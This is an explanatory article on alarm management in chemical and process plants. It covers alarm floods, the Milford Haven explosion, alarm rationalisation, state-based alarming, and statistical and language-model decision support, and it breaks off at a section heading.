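# Alarm management and AI decision support for operators of chemical and process plants

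## What does an operator do when an alarm sounds, and why do alarm floods defeat the system?

Alarm management is the engineering practice of deciding which conditions in an industrial plant need an operator's attention, and keeping the alarms for them few and clear enough for a person to act on. Refineries, chemical works and gas terminals depend on it because their operators sit in a control room and seldom see the equipment. For decades engineers have also tried to build decision support, which is software that helps operators notice, diagnose or respond to problems. Some of it uses fixed logic to hide an alarm when the equipment it monitors is switched off. Some uses statistics to recognise a known fault in a burst of alarms, and the newest uses language models to propose what to do. How much this software can help depends on what operators do when an alarm sounds and where that process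 fails.

### The control room and the layers of protection

A plant's control system, often called a distributed control system, is a network of computers that reads the sensors, compares each reading with a target and adjusts valves to correct any difference. If a reactor warms by a degree, the system opens the cooling valve a little further without the operator's help. The operator supervises from a desk of screens, which show diagrams of the equipment with live readings, charts of past readings and a list of current alarms. According to *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article by the human-factors consultancy Human Reliability, one or two operators often manage an entire plant this way and cannot watch every reading at once.

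Alarms exist to cover that gap. *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. If nobody has to react to a message that a vessel has reached its working temperature, engineers call it an alert rather than an alarm.

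Alarms are one of several layers of protection. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) puts ordinary control first and the operator's response to alarms second. The third layer is the safety shutdown system, separate equipment that automatically stops the process at a dangerous limit, which is called a trip. Relief valves and the strength of the equipment come next, followed by the basic design of the plant.

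The operator is the only human among these layers. Plants keep an operator in this role partly to save money, since restarting after a trip can take a long time, and partly for safety, since every upset the operator corrects is one fewer demand on the shutdown system. Some hazards have no automatic trip, and the Energy Institute points out that the operator's response is then the last line of defence.

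### One alarm from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a reactor normally runs at 180 °C, its high-temperature alarm sounds at 195 °C, and the safety shutdown system stops it at 210 °C. If a cooling-water pump fails and the temperature rises by 1.5 °C a minute, the shutdown comes ten minutes after the alarm.

The operator has less than that, because a reactor does not cool as soon as someone acts. If the temperature keeps rising for three minutes after cooling returns, the operator must act within seven. IEC's international standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), calls this interval the allowable response time, the longest delay between the alarm and the operator's action that still avoids the consequence.

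At 195 °C a horn sounds and a line flashes in the alarm list. The operator, who may be on the telephone or busy with another unit, has to hear the horn, find the line and press a key to acknowledge the alarm, which silences the horn and stops the flashing. Acknowledging the alarm records that somebody has noticed it but doesn't change anything in the reactor. These steps might take about half a minute.

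To get oriented, the operator then opens the reactor's display and checks what state the unit is in, whether a technician is working on the sensor, and which neighbouring readings have changed. This might take a minute.

Diagnosis takes longer. A hot reactor can mean lost cooling, too much feed, a runaway reaction or a faulty thermometer, and the remedies differ. The operator compares the cooling-water flow with its usual value, looks for a second temperature reading and perhaps radios a colleague to check the pump. Peter Andow of the control-system maker Honeywell, writing around 2000, judged that diagnosis is usually the hardest part of handling an abnormal situation. In *Alarm performance improvement during abnormal situations*, he observed that even a simple fault can baffle an operator who has never seen it before. Diagnosis might take three minutes, and starting the standby pump and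 cutting the feed might take one more.

Five and a half of the seven minutes have passed. The temperature levels off and then falls. The alarm sounded at 195 °C but clears at 193 °C because engineers leave a small gap, called the deadband, between the two values. Without it, a reading that hovered around 195 °C would switch the alarm on and off repeatedly, creating a typical nuisance alarm, one that needs no action.

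The operator had ninety seconds to spare, which three other alarms at thirty seconds each would have used up. Lowering the alarm limit to 190 °C would give the operator about thirteen minutes before the trip instead of ten, but the alarm would also sound during ordinary temperature swings. According to Andow, many companies have tried tighter limits and got many spurious alarms.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

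Plants mostly take their targets from three documents. The oldest is EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published in 1999. EEMUA says that users of alarm systems developed it with input from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The current edition is the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009, now in its second edition, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016); ISA was starting on a third revision at the end of 2022. IEC 62682, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, first appeared in 2014 and reached its second edition in 2022. EEMUA 191 offers guidance, while the two standards also contain requirements that a plant must meet to claim conformity.

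The three documents are closely related. The IEC committee adapted its first edition from ISA-18.2 and tried to keep its terms and practices consistent with EEMUA 191. ISA then based its own 2016 edition on the IEC text. When the documents give the same number, it is therefore closer to one repeated judgement than to three separate findings.

The Energy Institute condensed the rates from the third edition of EEMUA 191 as follows, all of them for a single operator.

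| Plant condition | Alarm rate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Steady running | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Steady running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Upset | Under 10 in 10 minutes | Should be manageable |
| Upset | 20 to 100 in 10 minutes | Hard to cope with |
| Upset | More than 100 in 10 minutes | Excessive; operator likely to abandon the alarm system |

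An upset here is a departure from normal operation that the ordinary controls do not correct. The fourth edition of the EEMUA guide still covers performance metrics and also classifies alarm systems as robust, stable, reactive or overloaded.

The steady-running figures are based on the view that alarms should take up no more than a third of an operator's time, because the operator needs the rest to watch and adjust the plant. That allows 100 seconds per alarm at one alarm every five minutes, and 200 seconds at one every ten minutes. The reactor alarm above took 330 seconds, so even at the acceptable rate, operators can stay within that third only if most alarms are much simpler.

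The control-system supplier Emerson gives an example of such benchmarks in a plant's regular performance report. The target is fewer than 288 alarms a day for each operator, or an average of one every five minutes, and the plant should take action above 432. No ten-minute period should contain more than ten alarms.

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle them. By convention, engineers count more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) considers the flood over once the rate drops below five in ten minutes, so a short lull does not split one flood into two. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, an operator can possibly keep up with even ten alarms in ten minutes only for a short time and only if the alarms are simple, and not for many such periods in a row.

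A low average alarm rate can hide floods. *Alarming discoveries* (Hollender, Evans and colleagues, 2016) plots six months of alarms from a petrochemical plant that averaged less than one alarm in ten minutes, the best band in the table, but regularly had floods of about 20 alarms in ten minutes, and sometimes more than 100. The usual target for time spent in flood, under one per cent, has a similar weakness, because it still allows up to 88 hours of floods a year. Floods tend to come during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets, when the operator most needs the alarms to work.

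### How one fault becomes a hundred alarms

Pipes connect the equipment in a plant, so a fault in one place changes the readings in many others. Suppose the failed cooling-water pump supplies eight coolers. Its low-pressure alarm sounds first. Within seconds, the flow through each cooler drops and sets off eight low-flow alarms, followed some minutes later by eight high-temperature alarms. Many readings have a second alarm limit beyond the first, so another eight alarms may follow. Pressure builds up in a distillation column that can no longer condense its vapour, and the units it feeds begin to run short. The pump failure has now set off more than 25 alarms.

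The order in which alarms arrive is an unreliable guide to the cause. Hollender and colleagues, who worked for the automation company ABB, explain that the order depends on how fast each part of the process reacts and where engineers have set the limits. An alarm with a tight limit on a distant flow can sound before one with a loose limit on the pump itself. An operator who starts with the oldest alarm in the list may therefore start with a symptom.

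Planned shutdowns cause a second kind of flood. When operators shut down a section of the plant on purpose, its flows fall to zero and its low-flow alarms sound, although nothing is wrong. These alarms are harmless unless a real fault occurs at the same time, because its alarms are then hard to pick out from the rest. State-based alarming, which automatically suppresses or changes alarms according to whether the equipment is running, prevents much of this flooding.

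Software-based control systems made both kinds worse. On older panels every alarm had its own lamp and wiring, but adding one to a modern system costs little or nothing. Andow noted that over some twenty years typical systems had grown from a few hundred alarms to many hundreds or thousands. Plants often added alarms and rarely deleted any. The remedy is alarm rationalisation, a review of whether each alarm should exist and, if so, what its limit, priority and response should be.

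Two of the design principles in EEMUA 191 are that every alarm should have a defined response and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out. A team can carefully check each alarm on its own, find that it meets both principles, and still end up with a system that fails in a flood, because one operator then has to respond to thirty alarms in the same few minutes.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

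The standard example of an alarm flood comes from a Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the official investigation. On a Sunday morning, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit, which supplied the others. That morning, staff shut down every unit of the adjoining Pembroke Cracking Company except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

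In that unit, flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and into the line to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. The flare system was not designed for so much liquid, and the outlet pipe failed on the knock-out drum, a vessel that catches liquid ahead of the flare. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, ignited about 110 metres away and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began.

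In the final 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly, each man would have had 4.7 seconds to notice, understand and deal with each one. This rate is equivalent to 257 alarms in ten minutes, two and a half times the level at which operators would be expected to abandon the alarm system under the later EEMUA benchmark.

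The alarms were only one of several causes of the accident. HSE found that their excessive number made the operators' response less effective, but it also found poor maintenance of plant and instruments, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control-room screens also gave no proper overview of the process. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false valve indication. Comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have exposed the error, and the Energy Institute suggests that a well-designed overview display might have given the operators the general picture they lacked. The figure of 275 alarms covers only the end of a five-hour upset, when most of the chances to recover had already passed.

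### Situation awareness, workload and trust

Researchers use three terms for what goes wrong in the operator's thinking in such a case, and most experiments on alarm displays and decision support measure at least one of them.

The Energy Institute divides situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and why, into gathering information, interpreting it and anticipating what comes next. A flood interferes with the gathering first, because important alarms scroll past among trivial ones. Experienced operators can often still make sense of the alarms they do see, because they recognise patterns and know from practice which alarms are informative. This skill is vulnerable to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an explanation one has already settled on and to discount the rest. An operator with the wrong explanation will then anticipate the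 wrong events, and a flood contains many alarms that seem to fit that explanation.

Workload is the mental demand of a task. Experimenters usually measure it with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration after finishing the task. Alarm counts are only a rough substitute, because ten alarms from one recognised fault may be less work than two that contradict each other. Human Reliability notes that alarms that stay active long after the operator has acknowledged them also add to workload, because they clutter the alarm list and process displays and can mask a new signal.

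Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on a signal or a piece of advice without checking it. Ideally it matches the source's reliability. Nuisance alarms lower trust, because an operator who has recently seen an alarm sound for no reason is less likely to attend to it promptly the next time, even if it is real. Trust can also be too high, as at Milford Haven, where the screen showed a valve as open when it was shut.

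### Four kinds of help

Decision support can assist at different stages of the operator's work, and the operator's remaining tasks depend on the stage, as the example of the failed cooling-water pump shows.

Filtering reduces or rearranges the alarms the operator sees. The software might hide the eight low-flow alarms that result from the stopped pump, or group them under one heading. The operator still has to work out what happened. If the filter wrongly hides an alarm that matters, the screen may not show that anything is missing.

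Diagnosing means naming a probable cause, in this case that the pump has stopped. This saves the operator the slowest step in the reactor example, but the operator still chooses the response and can check the diagnosis against the pump's discharge pressure if there is time.

Software called a recommender goes further and suggests a specific action, such as starting the standby pump and cutting the reactor feed by a fifth. The operator still carries out the action. The recommender may not show the diagnosis behind its advice, which leaves the operator with much less to check.

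Acting means the software starts the standby pump itself. Plants have long accepted a narrow form of this in safety shutdown systems, which act without an operator's approval. These systems respond to a few fixed limits that engineers have analysed and tested beforehand, and they nearly always respond by stopping the process. Software that picks among many possible actions during an upset would need a different kind of proof.

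One product can combine several of these. Andow described AEGIS, an early prototype from the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, which Honeywell and the large American oil refiners had formed in 1994. One component estimated the state of the plant, a second chose the next goal, a third planned how to reach it, and a fourth made sure the plan was carried out properly. The builders tested it on a simulated catalytic cracker, the same type of unit that failed at Milford Haven, and it handled every failure scenario. Operators from a similar plant reviewed the results favourably. But the team had modelled the failures in advance from operating experience, so the test showed little about how AEGIS would handle a fault that nobody had thought of. In separate field tests at three sites, the consortium's software for detecting abnormal states early was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, which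 Andow considered encouraging but too low for widespread use. Andow thought diagnostic software had progressed slowly because developers consistently underestimated the work of building and maintaining models of how a plant fails. Andow also doubted that any advanced tool would do much good in a plant that had not first put its basic alarm system in order.

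## How are alarm systems rationalised, and which steps can AI do?

Andow advises putting the basic alarm system in order before adding advanced tools, which amounts to recommending rationalisation. In that review, software can already count how often each alarm sounds, find alarms that tend to sound together and draft some of the written record. It is much worse at deciding which alarms a plant can do without, because that depends on faults that may never have happened there.

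### Agreeing the rules and listing the alarms

Rationalisation starts with an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm at the plant and how to assign priorities. Without one, two teams could make opposite decisions about identical pumps. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a guide from a company that sells rationalisation software, recommends a team of process and control engineers, plus operators from two shifts. Safety and maintenance specialists join when their subject comes up. The person who runs the meetings should have no responsibility for the part of the plant under review.

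The team then lists every tag (the label for one measured or controlled point), including tags that have no alarm, because according to Emerson one of these may give a better warning than the tag that has the alarm now. *Process Alarm Management* (Prathipati, 2017), a master's thesis on Norwegian offshore plants, put the alarm database of a typical installation at 40,000 to 150,000 alarms. At two minutes each, even 40,000 alarms would take a team 33 forty-hour weeks.

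Plants can shorten the review by treating similar equipment together. The City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standards* (2022), written for its water and sewer department, contains standard alarm designs for pumps, mixers, blowers and other common machines. Plants with newer control systems still need the review. Prathipati reports that Norway's petroleum regulator examined the alarm systems of seven offshore facilities between 2000 and 2002 and found essentially the same weaknesses in all of them, regardless of age or supplier.

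### Four questions for each alarm

According to Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts*, a team should be able to state any alarm's cause, the corrective action, how quickly the operator must respond, and what happens if nobody does. An alarm with no corrective action is a candidate for removal. Emerson does not count acknowledging the alarm, watching the control system deal with it or writing in the logbook as actions, because none of them affects the event.

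Emerson also asks whether the operator needs the alarm in the plant's current operating state, and whether another alarm already announces the same event. If two alarms announce the same event, the team keeps the one that indicates it better.

The Energy Institute is more cautious about removing alarms. An alarm that calls for no physical action may still help the operator make better decisions as an upset develops. An apparent duplicate may be the early sign that prompts experienced operators to check for other symptoms of a particular fault. The team therefore has to ask operators how they use an alarm, because this can differ from its official purpose.

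### One alarm worked through

The hypothetical reactor from the previous section runs at 180 °C, warms by 1.5 °C a minute if it loses cooling and trips at 210 °C. The team records a failed cooling-water pump as one likely cause of its high-temperature alarm, and lists the response as starting the standby pump and cutting the feed. If nobody acts, the plant loses a day's production.

The alarm limit depends on how long this takes. The operator needs 5.5 minutes, and the temperature keeps rising for another three minutes after that. In those 8.5 minutes the reactor warms by 12.75 °C, so an alarm set above about 197 °C would come too late. If ordinary temperature swings reach 191 °C, an alarm set below that will sound when nothing is wrong. The team picks 195 °C, which leaves the operator 90 seconds to spare.

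The next step is to set each alarm's priority. The Energy Institute summarises four methods from EEMUA 191. The simplest to show is a priority matrix, which multiplies a score for the hazard by a score for the time until the consequence. In the example below, the scores are invented, and a result of 5 or less is low priority while 12 or more is high.

| Consequence if nobody acts | Over 15 minutes (×1) | 5 to 15 minutes (×2) | Under 5 minutes (×3) |
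|---|---|---|---|
| Product out of specification (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, low |
| Unit trips, a day's production lost (3) | 3, low | 6, medium | 9, medium |
| Release or injury possible (6) | 6, medium | 12, high | 18, high |

The trip would come ten minutes after the alarm, so the alarm scores 3 × 2 = 6 and gets medium priority. If the reactor had no automatic shutdown, the same alarm would score 12 and get high priority. The alarm philosophy has to state whether teams may assume that the shutdown works, or they will score similar alarms differently.

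Priorities are useful only if few alarms are high priority. The EEMUA target is about 5 per cent high, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. A busy operator uses priority to decide which alarm to deal with first, but the Energy Institute stresses that it is not a guide to which alarms to ignore.

The team also has to choose the deadband. Suppose the temperature hovers near the 195 °C limit and the thermometer gives these readings at ten-second intervals: 194.6, 195.2, 194.7, 195.3, 194.4 and 195.1 °C. Without a deadband, the alarm sounds three times in a minute. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a simulated chemical plant for testing AI agents, gives a formula to prevent this. A high alarm with limit L and deadband h comes on when the reading reaches L and clears only when it falls below L − h. With a deadband of 2 °C, the same readings produce one alarm. A deadband of 16 °C would be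 far too wide, because the alarm would not clear until the reactor fell below 179 °C, which is colder than its normal temperature.

An on-delay prevents alarms from brief spikes by sounding the alarm only if the reading stays past the limit for a set time. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a standard for exchanging industrial data, uses the example of a motor, which normally draws a large current for a moment when it starts but has a problem if the current stays high. The delay also reduces the time the operator has to respond. On the reactor, a 60-second delay would use two thirds of the 90 seconds to spare, so the team chooses ten seconds.

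A master alarm database records each alarm's limit, priority, deadband and delay, together with its causes, consequence and response. The reasons matter when somebody later proposes a change. The Energy Institute describes an organisation that removed or reclassified alarms on the advice of experienced operators. It then had to reinstate several because a risk assessment showed that the plant's layers of protection depended on them.

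A change to the plant can also make an alarm ineffective, even if its settings stay the same. If engineers raise the feed rate and the reactor then warms by 2 °C a minute after a cooling failure, the time from alarm to trip falls from 10 minutes to 7.5, but the response still takes 8.5 minutes. Change control therefore has to cover changes to the process as well as to the alarm settings.

### Alarms that depend on the plant's state

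The reactor alarm is what ISA (2019) calls a basic alarm, with a limit and perhaps a delay or deadband. Enhanced or advanced alarms, such as state-based alarms, need extra logic.

Emerson calls state-based alarming the only method proven to control alarm floods, but it sells software for state-based alarming, so the claim deserves some caution. It also cites a finding by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium that a plant's peak alarm rate has little to do with how thoroughly the plant has rationalised its alarms. This fits the fact that one fault can set off many alarms, each of which is justified on its own.

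Engineers divide the plant into sections and list the possible states of each. They then write logic to detect the current state, and they choose alarm settings for each state. Emerson's example is a steam generator, which boils water with heat from a hot process stream. The logic checks the flows of the hot stream, the water going in and the steam coming out. If at least two of these flows are above their limits, the generator counts as running. Otherwise it counts as shut down, and the system suppresses the alarms for low steam pressure, low water level and low flow. The alarms for high pressure and high level stay active, because neither should occur in an idle generator.

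Using two flows out of three protects the logic against one bad meter, but a real fault can still look like a shutdown. If the steam meter fails and reads zero, the other two flows keep the logic in its running state, so nothing seems wrong. If the water pump then stops, two of the three readings are low, so the logic switches to the shutdown state and suppresses the low-level alarm. The hot stream keeps heating a vessel that is losing its water, and the alarm, which Emerson's example gives high priority, does not sound.

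Engineers could require all three flows to be low before the logic declares a shutdown. In this case, the hot stream would keep the alarms active. A meter stuck at a high reading would cause nuisance alarms during a real shutdown, but that is safer than a missing alarm. Engineers can find such cases beforehand by running each serious fault through the logic with one instrument failed at a time. Operators also need to see which state the system has detected and which alarms it has suppressed, so they can notice a mistake. Valve positions alone would be poor evidence of the state, since at Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open.

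### Statistics that find nuisance alarms

In the most established form of automated help, a program counts the alarms in the log and ranks them by how often they sound. It can also identify chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly, and stale alarms, which stay on for days. With stored sensor readings, it can calculate how many alarms a different limit or deadband would have produced, as with the six temperature readings above.

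These programs find nuisance alarms more easily than they find the causes. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) lists small fluctuations, closely connected equipment and information unrelated to safety as common causes. A deadband or delay can stop the alarms caused by small fluctuations, but dealing with the other causes requires some knowledge of the plant.

In one of the Energy Institute's worked examples, a low-temperature alarm on a column has a limit of 12 °C. Its instrument is exposed to the weather, so the alarm would be on throughout cold days, and operators often override it. An alarm log would show that something is wrong, but not that the operating procedure tells staff to run the process below 12 °C, which means the limit itself makes no sense.

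Emerson (2026) announced in July that the Petromidia refinery in Romania had cut its alarms by over 95 per cent, from more than two million a month in normal operation to fewer than 50,000. Emerson's software ranked the worst alarms, and engineers checked proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression against recorded plant data. In a case study of the project, Emerson (2026) explains that a fairly small number of alarms had caused a disproportionate share of the total. All of these figures come from Emerson, which sells the software.

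The case study reports a new rate of about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes and describes it as within recommended limits. This is well under the ten that EEMUA 191 allows during an upset, but more than three times the guide's target for steady running, which the case study itself quotes as one alarm every ten minutes.

The project probably removed many alarms that operators were already ignoring, and so reduced their real work by much less than 95 per cent. Fifty thousand alarms a month is about 12 every ten minutes across the refinery. At 3.5 per operator every ten minutes, that means roughly three operators share them. Two million a month would have given each of the same three or so operators about 140 alarms every ten minutes, or one every four seconds. Nobody can respond at that pace, so they must have been ignoring most of them.

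Removing nuisance alarms is worthwhile because it makes real alarms easier to see, but a lower alarm count does not prove that the plant is safer. The count falls when engineers fix a chattering alarm, but also when they raise a limit and leave the operator too little time to respond, or suppress an alarm that somebody needed. Emerson reports no figures for accidents, missed alarms, response times or the size of alarm floods after the change. Experiments can test whether operators perform better with fewer alarms. Engineers can check their own plant's system by listing every hazard that depends on an operator's response and confirming that each still has an alarm that sounds in time.

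That list also guards against the typical error of using frequency statistics to remove an alarm because it has never sounded. The Energy Institute points out that the highest-priority alarms are usually the ones that sound least often. Petromidia kept only four or five days of alarm history before the project and now keeps nearly two months. An alarm that sounds at random once a year on average has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in five days of records and a 15 per cent chance in two months. Its absence from the log is therefore almost no evidence that the plant can do without it.

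Before deleting an alarm that never sounds, the team should look for the scenario that would trigger it and check whether any hazard study relies on the alarm. They should also test it, since its sensor may have failed or someone may have disabled it.

### Models that group related alarms

Other programs look for related alarms, so that engineers can merge them, suppress some or show them as a group. One common technique, association rule mining, searches the alarm log for rules such as "when alarm A sounds, alarm B follows within five minutes". A rule's confidence is the share of A's occurrences that B follows within that time. *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis*, from December 2023, combined such rules with correlation to find which alarm in a related group came first. Software that recognises alarm floods as they happen uses similar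 ideas.

The second alarm in a rule may be needed even when the rule's confidence is high. Suppose that over a year a "pump stopped" alarm sounds 20 times and a low-flow alarm on the same pipe follows every time. The rule linking them has a confidence of 100 per cent, so a program might propose deleting the low-flow alarm. But the low-flow alarm also sounds six times while the pump is running, because a filter has blocked. Without it, the operator would have no warning of the blockage. A better solution is to suppress the low-flow alarm only while the pump is stopped.

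To catch this mistake, engineers can calculate the rule's confidence in both directions. The confidence that low flow means a stopped pump is only 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent, and the six exceptions are the cases to investigate. In a year without blocked filters, both figures would have been 100 per cent, so the team also has to check the piping diagram for other causes of low flow.

The order in which alarms arrive can mislead a program as well as an operator. When a cooling-water pump fails, the reactor temperature may rise first and the pressure in a distillation column some minutes later. A program that receives only those two alarms may wrongly identify the hot reactor as the cause of the high pressure, although the pump failure caused both. *Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena*, a 2026 paper, deals with false links of this kind and with choosing a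 smaller set of readings to alarm on. According to the paper, sensors often cannot measure the fault itself. The true cause may then be missing from the data, however large the alarm log is.

Combining alarm history with other records can help a team fill in the corrective action for an alarm, especially where experienced operators have never written down what they do. Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* describes how the oil company connected its alarm history with operators' actions, their outcomes and a map of how the equipment fits together. A learned model then identified the best response to specific alarms, and people checked its results in a process similar to rationalisation. This approach helps less with rare alarms, because the history contains only faults that have occurred and responses that somebody tried.

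### Language models that draft the record

A language model can work from a plant's procedures, diagrams and hazard studies instead of the alarm log. In principle, it could draft the cause, consequence and response for every alarm, including those that have never sounded. As of December 2026, few tests of this have been published, and the closest ones cover only part of the job.

In *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026) tested a tightly controlled version. Their system stores the equipment, faults, symptoms, causes and actions in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and fills in common fault patterns from templates. An ordinary database query puts these facts in a table. A language model then turns each row into an explanation for operators and a rule that a computer can check. The model, OpenAI's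 GPT-4o mini, is small and now rather old, and is instructed not to invent limits, tags or equipment.

On a small plant that mixes and bottles liquids, the system produced a 15-row table covering eight faults. The researchers found no invented equipment in the explanations, and automatic checks found no contradictions among the rules. These results are encouraging, but the language model only reworded facts already in the database, so the test did not show whether it could find a cause the engineers had missed. The researchers judged the explanations by reading them and did not compare the table with one from an experienced team.

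The table also covers only part of the information that rationalisation requires. It has columns for the cause and the action, but none for the consequence or the time available, both of which a team needs to set a priority. Some of the actions it lists are themselves alarms, but rationalisation requires every alarm to have its own action.

Models with more freedom have done much worse on a related task. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested them on hazard and operability studies, in which a team asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature departed from its intended value. The answers include causes, consequences and safeguards, much like an alarm record. Only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios were semantically valid. The safeguards they proposed leaned heavily towards procedures, and in an alarm review the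 same bias could add work for operators where changing the equipment would be better. The study dates from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so the current rate may be much higher, but a plant would have to measure it on its own alarms.

The likely error is a plausible consequence that has no basis in the plant. For the reactor alarm, a model might write that overheating could rupture the vessel. In the matrix above, that would raise the score from 6 to 12 and the priority from medium to high. But if the hazard study shows that the shutdown system and relief valve prevent a rupture, the high priority is wrong. Repeated across thousands of alarms, this mistake would push the share of high-priority alarms far above 5 per cent, and the priorities would no longer help an operator choose which alarm to respond to first.

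Each consequence in the draft should cite a passage in the plant's hazard study, and a process engineer should read the passage and confirm that it supports the consequence. If there is no such passage, the field should stay blank until the team has discussed it. *Safety System Complexity* (Parham, 2026) describes a system that makes this check easier. The system uses language models to connect evidence from piping diagrams, hazard analyses, change records and incident reports, and an engineer can trace every answer to its source.

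Parham's system also flags disagreements between documents, which may prove more useful than drafting. For instance, comparing alarm settings with operating procedures could have exposed the 12 °C alarm. Commercial products have started to offer similar help. Emerson's *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026) describes software with a built-in language model that classifies nuisance alarms and prepares them for engineers to review.

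That review also takes time, and it is easy to approve a fluent draft without much thought. Before relying on drafts, a plant could have its team rationalise fifty alarms without the model and then compare the results with the model's drafts. The fifty should include some alarms that have never sounded, because the team will have the least experience to check those drafts against.

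## How does software recognise an alarm flood or predict the next alarm?

Even after careful rationalisation, one fault can set off dozens of justified alarms. Most plants keep a log of earlier floods, and a given fault tends to produce similar alarms each time. Software can therefore compare a flood in progress with the log and suggest the cause while the operator is still reading the alarm list. Other software is meant to warn the operator before an alarm sounds. Both approaches depend heavily on the plant's history, and their published accuracy figures often come from tests that are easier than a real upset.

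### Matching a flood with earlier ones

The established matching technique is sequence alignment, which biologists developed to compare proteins and DNA. One version, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, finds the most similar stretches of two sequences, even when some items are missing or extra. *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Alarm Flood Monitoring and Analysis*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Alberta (Parvez, 2023), illustrates the algorithm with simple scores. A match adds 1 point, a mismatch subtracts 0.5, and a gap, where an alarm in either sequence is skipped, subtracts 0.2.

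Suppose a cooling-water pump once failed and set off four alarms in this order: low pump pressure (P), low cooler flow (F), high reactor temperature (R) and high column pressure (C). In today's flood, the order is P, R, T, C, where T is an unrelated tank-level alarm. The flow alarm is missing.

The software fills in a grid with a row for each of today's alarms and a column for each past one. Every cell holds the best score of any alignment that ends there. To calculate it, the software starts with the score diagonally above and to the left, and adds 1 if the two alarms match or subtracts 0.5 if they differ. It also subtracts 0.2 for a gap from the score directly above and from the score directly to the left. The cell gets the highest of these three results, or zero if all are negative. Cells outside the grid count as zero.

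| Today's alarm | Past: P | Past: F | Past: R | Past: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| T | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

For example, the cell where R meets R holds 1.8, which is the 0.8 diagonally above it plus 1 for the match. The highest score in the grid is 2.6. Tracing it back gives three matches (P, R and C), which add 3, and two gaps (F and T), which subtract 0.4. Parvez divides 2.6 by 4, the highest score the shorter sequence could have had, to get a similarity of 0.65. A past flood with the order C, F, R, P would have a similarity of 0.25, because no two of its alarms match today's in the same order.

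This strictness about order causes trouble when two alarms sound almost together and either can come first. Parvez uses an existing modification that gives partial credit according to the time *t* between the two alarms in the past flood. The weight is *w* = exp(−*t*²/2σ²), where σ sets the tolerance. With the scores above, the cell's match score becomes 1.5*w* − 0.5. If σ is ten seconds, two alarms that sounded five seconds apart in the past flood and have now swapped places score 0.82 each instead of −0.5. If they sounded a minute apart, each scores almost exactly −0.5.

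The software starts once ten alarms have arrived within ten minutes. As more arrive, it adds rows to the grid and ranks past floods by their similarity to the live one. Parvez tested this on six months of alarms from a refinery's coking plant, which turns heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. The log contained 103 floods, averaging about 30 alarms each. Discarding irrelevant past floods and alarms before alignment reduced the time for the first ranking from 27 seconds to 1.4.

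In the thesis's main example, the test flood consisted of 24 alarms early on 2 February 2020. The software immediately found 11 floods with a similarity of at least 0.82, all dated in the few days after the test flood. Every earlier flood had a similarity of zero at that point, so the software would have had nothing useful to show that night. It could have helped with the later floods in the series if somebody had worked out the cause of the first one and recorded it correctly.

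### Predicting which alarms come next

Software can use the same log to predict the remaining alarms in a flood. Parvez's method first drops alarms that rarely occur with the others, then finds past floods that resemble the current one. The alarms that followed the same point in those floods become candidates, and the method keeps those with a strong link to the alarms that have already sounded.

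The software judges the link between two alarms partly by confidence, a measure used for association rules. Confidence is the share of cases with the first alarm in which the second also appears. High confidence means little if the second alarm appears in nearly every flood, so the software also calculates how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. In the refinery data, one alarm accompanied another in 80 per cent of cases, 1.55 times as often as expected by chance, with an average delay of 75 seconds.

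Over ten test floods, the method predicted 79 per cent of the remaining alarms, or 89 per cent if irrelevant alarms are left out. This measure does not penalise wrong predictions. In one flood, the software predicted 18 alarms, including 11 of the 15 that followed, but the other seven did not sound again in that flood. Parvez also chose the method's settings by testing them on the same ten floods, so accuracy on new floods would probably be lower. Parvez did not separately test the method on floods caused by faults that were missing from the log.

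The software predicted timing much less precisely. It estimated that the first of those alarms would come 0 to 137 seconds later, and the alarm came after 13 seconds. An operator can hardly plan around such a wide range.

### Classifying a flood from its first alarms

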